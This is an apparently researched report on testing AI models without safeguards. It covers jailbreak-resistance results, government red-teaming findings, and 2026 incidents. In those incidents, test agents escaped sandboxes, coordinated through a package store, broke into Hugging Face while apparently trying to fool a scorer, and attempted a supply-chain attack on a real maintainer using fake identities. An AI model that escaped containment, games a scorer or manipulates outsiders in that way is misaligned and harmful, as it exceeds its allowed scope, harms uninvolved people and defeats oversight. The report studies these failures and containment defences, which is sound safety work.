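In the final version, a "probe" replaces the lightweight classifier. The probe is a simple formula that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. It adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of what is needed. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate classifier checks the text, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

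| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. In the original design, four of the 13 jailbreaks worked on all eight questions. These took an average of 27 hours to find. That design used cut-offs suitable for customers, which is probably much of the reason it did worse than the prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

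In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The one serious jailbreak took 30 hours. Anthropic estimates that this version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The fall in computing cost is large and easy to believe. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it depends on very few successful jailbreaks. At the original design's rate, attackers would have found between three and four serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts. If each attempt had the same small chance of success, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through. Expert attackers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier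 cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% also needs care, because the size of the fall depends on the baseline. The claim compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the fall about a third. They measured the new system in December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", where the safeguards score real conversations without acting on them.

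### Layers that look at different things

In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues also tested directly whether layers fail together, by comparing several classifiers' scores on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The scores of the probe and an ordinary classifier agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers. The probe and one ordinary classifier together also stopped more attacks than two ordinary classifiers and cost less to run.

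This happened even though the probe and the classifiers were trained on mostly the same examples. The likely reason is that they use different evidence. An ordinary classifier uses the text, which an attacker largely controls, while the probe uses the model's internal activity, which is harder to manipulate. Shared training examples therefore make joint failure more likely, but not certain. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

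### What changed after government tests

The most direct evidence that exposing weaknesses leads to better safeguards comes from tests by CAISI and AISI, which Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes. Anthropic gave the testers early versions of its classifiers, models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected, and internal documents on the safeguards' design and known faults. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked.

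The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer. Helpful-only versions also gave them a standard for judging how harmful an answer was. They found several kinds of weakness, before and after release:

| Weakness | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Misleading notes in the text could get it past a classifier | Patched the fault |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
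| Ciphers and substituted characters disguised requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Harmful text could pass when split into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to the filters |
| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards |

The restructuring is the most impressive of these repairs, because a patch for one jailbreak may not stop the next. The weaknesses involving split and disguised text closely resemble those that Cunningham and colleagues set out to fix, and they thank both institutes in their paper for testing versions of the system. The government tests probably contributed to the 2026 redesign, though Anthropic had other testers too.

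This account comes from the developer, which chose what to include and gave no scores from before and after the repairs. The governments confirm the outline. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the companies provided the in-depth access that the tests needed, and NIST (2025) mentions "concrete security improvements" from CAISI's work. Both refer readers to the companies' own posts for details.

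OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a similar case. From May to August 2025, AISI tested the biological safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI supplied helpful-only models, switched off individual safeguards on request and suspended its usual account bans. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers.

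According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full system became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and triggered so many alerts that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. Some of the faults were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material in or out unchecked. AISI found these by testing the whole product, and a capability evaluation of an unprotected model would have missed them.

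CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a way of hijacking the model. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product, but it attacked the released version.

### How long it takes to break them

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. However, some models are becoming harder to jailbreak. On biological misuse, an expert needed about 40 times as long to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's staff, says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The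 UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* likewise describes a rise from minutes to several hours.

Seven hours is a serious obstacle for a beginner, who would probably take far longer or give up, but not for an organised group with an expert. The figure also covers only the time needed to find a jailbreak, and the next person to use it may need just a few minutes. On the other hand, AISI cautions that its measure doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

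The improvement is also uneven. Davies reports that one model's biological safeguards took about 5 hours to break, but its safeguards against other kinds of harmful request took only about 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's explanation that the difference usually depends on "how much company effort and resource" has gone into the defences.

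Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can automate the search too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to look for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6.

Safeguards don't always improve from one model to the next, as the decline in GPT-6.2 Astra's jailbreak resistance showed. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* called that model's safeguards OpenAI's strongest to date, and the company made similar claims for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. All three claims could be true even if an expert could still break each system in a day. But FAR.AI failed to break two of four served models in July 2026, which suggests that the best safeguards can withstand at least some serious attempts.

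### The comparison that would settle it

None of these results comes from an experiment that compares testing an unprotected version first with testing only the protected system. Such an experiment would give two equally skilled teams the same model and the same number of hours. One team would start with the unprotected version, while the other would have only the protected system. The developer would put equal effort into fixing what each team found, producing two protected systems. Attackers who didn't know which was which would then try to break both, and the researchers would compare how long each took to break and how many harmless requests each refused.

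The before-and-after cases don't show how much access to unprotected versions helped. While government testers were examining Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, the companies were also hiring other testers, training new models and spending more on defences, any of which could have made the systems harder to break. Along with the unprotected versions, the government testers received internal documents and classifier scores and met frequently with engineers. They might have found most of the same faults with that help alone.

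The cases do show that testers found particular weaknesses and told the developers, who say they repaired them. For those faults, we can see that the report led to the repair without estimating the effect of the whole programme. The unprotected versions clearly helped with some of the work, since testers used them to develop attacks and judge the answers, and Anthropic used them to write training examples for its classifiers. It is unknown how many more faults this uncovered than the same hours spent testing the finished product would have.

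## When a test without safeguards harms outsiders

The benefits of testing a model without safeguards are hard to measure, but in the summer of 2026 it became clear that such tests can harm outsiders. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each disclosed hacking tests in which models with safeguards off had acted against real companies or people outside the test. In the most damaging case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

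### OpenAI's test and its containment

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent (a model with tools that let it act over many steps) a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to build a working attack on it. OpenAI uses such results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, according to its technical report of 26 August. Most of the harm came from agents running on an internal research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

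OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could see the models' full ability. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the models also had "reduced cyber refusals". The models ran without the system prompts that customers' versions have, and without a second model to check risky actions.

OpenAI relied on containment instead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact agents in other sandboxes. It could install software only through an internal store that fetched packages from outside. Many sandboxes shared this store, which was Artifactory, another company's product that OpenAI hosted itself. The agents found flaws in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about. They used the store to exchange messages, and then to reach the internet.

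### Two months of warnings

This had been going on since May, and OpenAI had noticed parts of it:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents that lacked a file they needed tried to reach the internet through the store and began leaving each other notes there | OpenAI reports no response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the store | A team saw some of the messages and the forbidden access at around this time |
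| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test probed the internal network | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the store crash | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the store and blocked the flaw they had found |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, a day after hacking tests resumed | OpenAI didn't notice |
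| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the link with Hugging Face |

The monitoring worked on 27 June, and staff knew where the activity came from, but they made the wrong decision about it. In early July, staff knew that agents had seized control of software used to confine them, yet hacking tests resumed two days after the discovery. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet realise how much the agents were communicating. Another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to act earlier.

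The delay may also have made the prototype more dangerous. OpenAI did some of the prototype's training while agents had the message board and the internet connection. When the company reviewed the training records, it found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for solving tasks with prohibited tools, and that agents used such tools more often as one training run went on.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 "workers" in the live dataset service and gained administrator-level access to part of the computing system. They took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also used four accounts belonging to other people on outside services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July it connected the break-in with its tests, and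 it said so publicly on 21 July.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. About 700 joined the attack. The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the May warnings.

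### The tasks that no model had solved

According to OpenAI, no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of these tasks are probably impossible because nobody can turn the flaw in question into a working attack, so an agent could pass them only by cheating. METR concludes that the agents were mostly looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. According to METR, the agents could already produce the right answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would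 check how they had got them. METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check.

An unsolved task was not enough to make an agent misbehave. If OpenAI spread its tens of thousands of agents evenly over the benchmark, at least a couple of thousand had unsolved tasks, and many of those never used the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked on a problem, and OpenAI had given some of them far more time to reason than the versions its customers use. The extra time was meant to bring out the models' full ability, but it also made them more likely to go beyond their task.

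Because impossible tasks reward cheating, testers could remove them as a precaution without losing any information about a model's skill. But testers can't always tell an impossible task from one that is just too hard for current models, and they need some very hard tasks to notice when a new model is much better than the last.

### AISI's tests of 25–28 July

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI's own tests began to go wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about a fifth.

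Unlike OpenAI's agents, which escaped, AISI's agents never tried to break out of their sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. The sandbox was meant to protect AISI's other systems, and it did not protect the people the agents encountered on the open internet.

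In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real open-source project, then created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public suspected that some of the code was malicious and opened it in a secure environment built for examining such code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

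AISI's instructions contributed to the problem. In some runs, a mistake in them led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going outside its scope, which put it in a similar position to an agent given an impossible ExploitGym task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

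AISI also had no system for monitoring the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic only on the morning of the 28th. Staff then ended every run within an hour, so live monitoring might have prevented most of the three days of activity.

Better instructions would probably have helped but would not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who are AISI's own staff, re-created the supply-chain attack in a simulation. Mythos 5 was working from a summary of its earlier progress, to which the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information, including that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The more they added, the more often the model acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm somebody. But it still attacked every time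 they let it carry on with the task.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, but it still did in 3 of 25 attempts. An instruction in the system prompt might have worked better than one in a summary, but a 12% failure rate is far too high if the instruction is outsiders' only protection.

Mythos 5 seems to have been unusually prone to this. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested in this way, including GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

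### A fault in a shared test environment

The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July had a more ordinary cause. Anthropic says its models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which models reached real systems. Two of the organisations affected hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Forkast reports that in one case, 15 real systems downloaded a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published.

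An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environment. It later traced the incidents its customers disclosed, including a separate one reported by OpenAI, to the same fault in a single test scenario. Developers that share a supplier can therefore be affected by the same mistakes, and a developer may not be able to check the containment for itself.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents too, initially for eight weeks. AISI is sharing the transcripts of its incident with METR for independent review.

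### What the missing safeguards might have prevented

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and also when it had the equivalent set-up for Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The effect is probably large, but its exact size is uncertain because OpenAI says only that the rate "can" fall this far and doesn't publish the rates or the number of runs.

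These figures compare the brief, general instructions that OpenAI gives its research models with the fuller set-up of a product, which for Codex includes instructions that encourage the model to stay within bounds. They don't measure the effect of classifiers. OpenAI found separately that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe, and that its review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

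Anthropic similarly believes that the missing guardrails would have blocked the behaviour in the incidents of 30 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic also says its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's tests.

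Both companies are judging their own products in hindsight. Their claims are plausible, because a classifier that blocks hacking should block much of a hacking test. However, Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in Anthropic's incident. This is because the model's written reasoning, though invalid, would have made its actions look justified.

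If a developer runs enough agents, it can remain almost certain that at least one will attack an outside system, even if each agent's chance of doing so falls 100-fold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 agents each have a 5% chance of attacking. About 1,000 would. If the chance falls to 0.05%, about 10 still would. In July the agents shared what they learned, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

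### Two conclusions from the same evidence

One conclusion is that tests without safeguards overstate the danger of the product. Customers can't use OpenAI's research prototype, and they get GPT-5.6 Sol with the safeguards that OpenAI removed for the test. AISI makes the same point about its own tests, which it ran under different conditions from those in which the public uses these models.

This is fair for someone using ChatGPT, but it is a weaker defence of Mythos 5, which Anthropic's vetted partners use without Fable 5's classifiers. AISI's set-up was therefore fairly close to how real organisations use the model, although iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that the partners get it for defensive work. Developers also run powerful models internally, and AISI itself warns that harm may come from agents in research settings as well as from people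 who misuse public models.

If the product's safeguards would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, then removing them without adequate containment helped cause it. If OpenAI uses the 100-fold figure to reassure its customers, it must also accept that its test put outsiders in more danger than the product would have. Neither Hugging Face nor the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had agreed to take part.

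Developers get most of the benefit of these tests while outsiders bear part of the risk, so developers have too little reason to spend money and time on containment. The Record reports that the incidents have raised questions about liability. Making developers pay for the damage would give them a stronger reason to contain their tests, but only when somebody notices the damage and traces it to a test.

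Supporters can reply that these tests served their purpose. AISI says it exists to uncover precisely this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely available. The reply has some merit, because AISI had never before seen a model aim social engineering (manipulating people into granting access or approval) at real people. With the classifiers on, the agents would probably not have got far enough to do so.

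OpenAI and AISI were trying to measure hacking skill. Because their precautions were inadequate, they also discovered that their models would attack outsiders. AISI describes its test as "controlled", but the malicious code stayed out of a public project only because a stranger rejected it. AISI has since studied the same behaviour in simulation, which shows that testers didn't need to endanger anyone to learn about it.

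A serious weakness of simulations is that models may recognise them. A model that does may behave better because it suspects it is being tested, or worse because nobody real can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their re-creation of the attack because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Real incidents are more convincing evidence, although even there Mythos 5 described its real targets as simulated. But better evidence doesn't justify involving people who haven't agreed to take part.

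### Removing the filters and keeping the barriers

The argument for testing without safeguards applies only to safeguards that hide what a model can do. It gives no reason to remove the barriers that protect outsiders. For a hacking test, the main protections divide roughly as follows:

| Protection | Does it hide hacking ability? | Can it stay on during the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and hacking classifiers | Yes, because they block the task | No |
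| Instructions to stay within the task | Probably not much, if the task is solvable | Yes |
| Limits on network access | Sometimes, if the model needs outside tools | Yes, with copies of the tools inside the test environment |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Only when it raises a false alarm | Yes |

OpenAI and AISI had good reason to turn off classifiers, but much less reason to leave clear limits out of the instructions or to run the tests without effective live monitoring. OpenAI doesn't say whether its production instructions also reduced the number of tasks that models solved legitimately. If they didn't, testers could use similar instructions in every capability test and still measure capability almost as well.

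Limiting network access is a harder trade-off. A real attacker can download tools and look things up, so a model tested without internet access may score lower than it would in an attacker's hands. Testers can put copies of the tools inside the test environment, but OpenAI's package store was meant to serve much the same purpose, and the agents got out through it. Anything that connects the agents to the outside needs its own barriers.

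Containment also has to withstand the skill that testers want to measure, and they must choose the barriers before they know how capable the model is. OpenAI designed its controls around its understanding of the threat at the time, and AISI admits that it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It would be safer to assume that a new model is considerably better at hacking than the last one, start it fully isolated, and add connections only when a test needs them.

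Even good barriers may fail, so the model's own conduct during the test also matters. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If a model already attempts the hacking tasks without refusing, disconnecting its classifiers is safer than retraining it to comply, because retraining can weaken other good behaviour that helps protect outsiders.

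### Changes since July

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package store from its research sandboxes and stopped all use of the research prototype. By November, OpenAI was arguing that developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access. It regularly has teams of its strongest models try to escape its containment or contact agents they should be isolated from. It now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

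OpenAI staff are now also supposed to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, they would probably have stopped the ExploitGym test on 27 June, since they knew the activity was real. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and the next one may look different.

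Anthropic paused all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, according to Forkast. AISI's runs with Mythos 5 went wrong between 25 and 28 July, so either the pause didn't cover AISI or Forkast's description is too broad. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said the company was analysing both its own incidents and AISI's in depth. Halting tests protects outsiders completely while it lasts, but the developer learns nothing about new hacking abilities, so a halt can only be temporary.

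AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, and anyone who wants it for a test has to justify it. AISI is also introducing finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that the intended solution to each task works. It has scanned about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, iTnews reports. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

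In July, a third party's mistake gave Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during a test, and the model altered a real website's database. According to Kumari, Meta will now require independent confirmation that a test environment is isolated, and will keep the names of real companies out of its scenarios.

Three US agencies published guidance on 16 October for organisations that train and test advanced agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists some of the guidance's recommendations. Agents should be able to reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway that the operator monitors. The operator should test the controls before relying on them and decide in advance when to shut a test down. Senior leaders should accept the level of risk before a test starts or resumes. These measures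 would have addressed many of the failures in July, but the guidance is voluntary.

Kumari reports that around 400 scientists from 34 countries have called for industry-wide containment standards and independent oversight. They also think the most advanced models should at first be isolated from outside networks. METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and examine their training data.

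AISI has since shown how testers can remove the filters without exposing outsiders. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight recent models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, hacking challenges in 100 scenarios. They turned off the cyber classifiers but simulated the whole environment, including targets outside the model's task. Models other than Mythos 5 also attacked those targets, but none of the attacks could harm anyone.

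A model may recognise a simulation, so such results aren't a reliable measure of how often it would behave badly in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because some models also say they are in a simulation when they are dealing with real users.

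## Whether secrecy about weaknesses makes a model safer

AISI's researchers published the results of their simulated attacks. People who favour security through obscurity, which relies on attackers not knowing a system's weaknesses, would have preferred the results to stay private. But a developer can choose not to look for weaknesses, to look and keep the findings private, or to look and publish them. An objection to one of these choices may not apply to the others.

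Testing a model helps attackers only if the results get out, so a developer that accepts the argument against publishing can still test an unprotected version and keep the results private. A critic who also objects to the testing needs another reason, such as the risk that the unprotected version is stolen or that outsiders are harmed. Private results can leak, and a file of working jailbreaks would be worth stealing, but that is a reason to guard the file rather than to avoid testing.

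A developer that doesn't look for weaknesses in its model has no findings to keep secret, but the weaknesses are still there. Once the model is on sale, anyone with an account can search for them, and the developer, which is best placed to fix them, may be the last to find out. The serious disagreement is about what to do with weaknesses once someone has found them.

### A system the enemy already knows

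In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who taught in Paris, listed the requirements for a military cipher, including that the system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, returned to this principle in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005). He explains that if the enemy knows the cipher, security can lie only in the key, a piece of secret information that the users can change. An army that loses a cipher machine can issue new keys, but it would have to invent another machine if it had relied on keeping the first one secret.

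In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made "open design" one of their principles for computer security. They argued that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than the design of a whole system. Outsiders can then review the design without weakening the protection. They also thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system's design secret.

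Open design still requires a secret key, and it isn't obvious what the key would be in a language model. A good key is easy to replace, and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one. A served model's parameters are secret, but replacing them means training another model, and an attacker with a jailbreak doesn't need them. Classifiers are easier to replace, but each time a classifier blocks one wording and allows another, the attacker learns something about what it blocks.

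Account credentials are the closest thing to a key. The developer can issue and revoke them, and knowing how the login works doesn't let anyone in without them. Anthropic relies on this kind of control when it limits Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Credentials protect a public product much less, because an attacker can sign up like everyone else.

The refusals and classifiers of a public chatbot have no real equivalent of an encryption key. They sort requests by apparent meaning, much as a spam filter sorts email, and a well-disguised request gets through because the system misclassifies it. Kerckhoffs's advice still applies in part, because developers should assume that attackers will work out the design. But developers can't be sure that the safeguards will hold once that happens, so keeping some details secret may be worthwhile. Anthropic has published sample rules and an account of how it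 builds its classifiers, but the public can't download the classifiers.

### Why openness can help both sides equally

Supporters of open-source software say that publishing a program's code lets more people find and fix its flaws. Companies that keep their code private reply that publication helps attackers find the same flaws. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), argued that both effects are real and that they cancel out under certain assumptions.

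Testers tend to find the easiest flaws first. They might soon find one that causes a failure every ten minutes, then one that causes a failure every 42 minutes, and so on. As they fix these, the remaining flaws are harder to find. In a large system with many flaws, the failure rate after t hours of testing is roughly:

failure rate = K ÷ t

The failure rate is K divided by the hours of testing, where K is a constant that depends on how good the system was to begin with. If K is 10 and testers have spent 1,000 hours on a closed system, the failure rate is 0.01 per hour, so an attacker who starts looking now can expect to find a flaw after about 100 hours.

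Suppose instead that the system had been open from the start, and that openness makes every hour of searching λ times as productive, with λ = 4. The testers' 1,000 hours would have done the work of 4,000, which lowers the rate to 10 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0025 for each hour of ordinary searching. But an hour of the attacker's time is now worth four ordinary hours, so the rate the attacker sees is 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01, the same as before. In general:

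λ × K ÷ (λ × t) = K ÷ t

The two effects cancel only if both sides get the advantage:

| Who searches four times as productively | Failures per hour of attack | Attacker's expected search |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.01 | 100 hours |
| Testers and attackers | 0.01 | 100 hours |
| Attackers only | 0.04 | 25 hours |
| Testers only | 0.0025 | 400 hours |

If a developer tests a closed system and its details then leak, attackers have an advantage that the testers lacked. CAISI and AISI have the advantage over attackers when they get unprotected versions and classifier scores that the public never sees. By this calculation, a developer does best by giving its testers every advantage and keeping those advantages from attackers, and the worst option is not to look for flaws at all. After only 100 hours of testing, an attacker would need about 10 hours to find a flaw, even if the developer had kept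 every detail secret.

However, Anderson points out that even if access to the code made a few dozen paid testers 100 times as productive, tens of thousands of outside testers would soon contribute more. Their work improves ordinary software as long as they report what they find. But someone who discovers a jailbreak may use it or share it with friends instead of reporting it, which helps attackers without helping the developer.

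### Where language models differ

Anderson's result that open and closed systems are equally secure assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that the developer fixes each one immediately. He did not claim that the two are equally secure in practice, and he wanted to draw attention to the cases where those assumptions fail. They fail in several ways for language models.

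Programmers can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but a jailbreak doesn't reveal a faulty line to change. The developer can train the model or a classifier on the new attack, but this may not stop a slightly different version, and it may make the system refuse harmless requests. Some of this work may also be lost when a new model replaces the old one. Anderson expects newly added code to account for most of a program's failures, and a new language model is in effect nearly all new code. A new model can also resist jailbreaks less well than the one it replaces, as GPT-6.2 Astra did.

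A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repair the safeguards for every customer at once. Ordinary software companies can't do this so easily. Anderson observed in 2005 that most network attacks used published flaws that already had patches, because many customers hadn't installed them. For an open-weight model, the problem is permanent, because the developer can't recall the old version and an attacker has no reason to upgrade.

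Flaws may also be related, so that finding one leads to others. For some 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with specialised processors whose design few outsiders had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and Anderson says the technology became largely ineffective. Supporters of secrecy can point to the 20 years without published attacks, but the lack of outside testing left the banks with many weaknesses to deal with at once. A published jailbreak could similarly lead attackers to many related ones, although the developer might then be able to block them all with one change.

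If flaws are numerous, rare and unrelated, fixing them one by one does little good. Anderson gives the example of a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw the attacker found. OpenAI had a similar problem in July. It says it told JFrog, the maker of its package store, about one flaw on 6 July, and that by 8 July OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet through a different one.

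Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, drew what Anderson calls a disturbing conclusion from this. If flaws are unrelated, publishing and fixing one barely protects the people who install the patch, because so many others remain, and it makes everybody else trivial to attack. It isn't clear how far this applies to jailbreaks. There are practically unlimited ways to phrase a request, but many successful disguises work on the same principle. The time AISI's experts needed rose from minutes to hours, which suggests that repairs to a served model can make a difference.

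### When publication favours attackers

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) weighs how much a disclosure would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. A hidden defence, such as a pit covered with leaves, works best against the first attack. It works less well if attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each failure and tell one another what happened. Attackers can usually do this with computer systems, so secrecy tends to be less useful there than in physical security.

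By this standard, secrecy does little to protect a chatbot against hobbyist jailbreakers, who can try thousands of prompts, see the results at once and share them. It protects better against someone trying to make a biological weapon, because very few people attempt this, they have good reason not to share what they learn, and a beginner may not know whether an answer is correct. Account bans also make secrecy more useful by limiting how many attempts an attacker can learn from.

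*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shapiro and Dafoe, 2020) argues that AI researchers have borrowed too readily from computer security, where publication often helps defenders. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether they could use it, whether an effective defence exists, and how quickly that defence can spread. A software company can often send out a patch in days, but many harmful uses of AI have no equivalent fix.

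A developer can fix a weakness in a model it hosts without outside help. But if a test shows that models can help people evade DNA screening, fixing one model leaves the others able to help. DNA suppliers have to improve their checks, which may take months, and publishing the details would help attackers in the meantime. If the test reveals a new way to make a pathogen more harmful, there may be no good defence for years. The case for withholding details is therefore strongest for the worst biological findings and weak for a jailbreak that the developer has already blocked.

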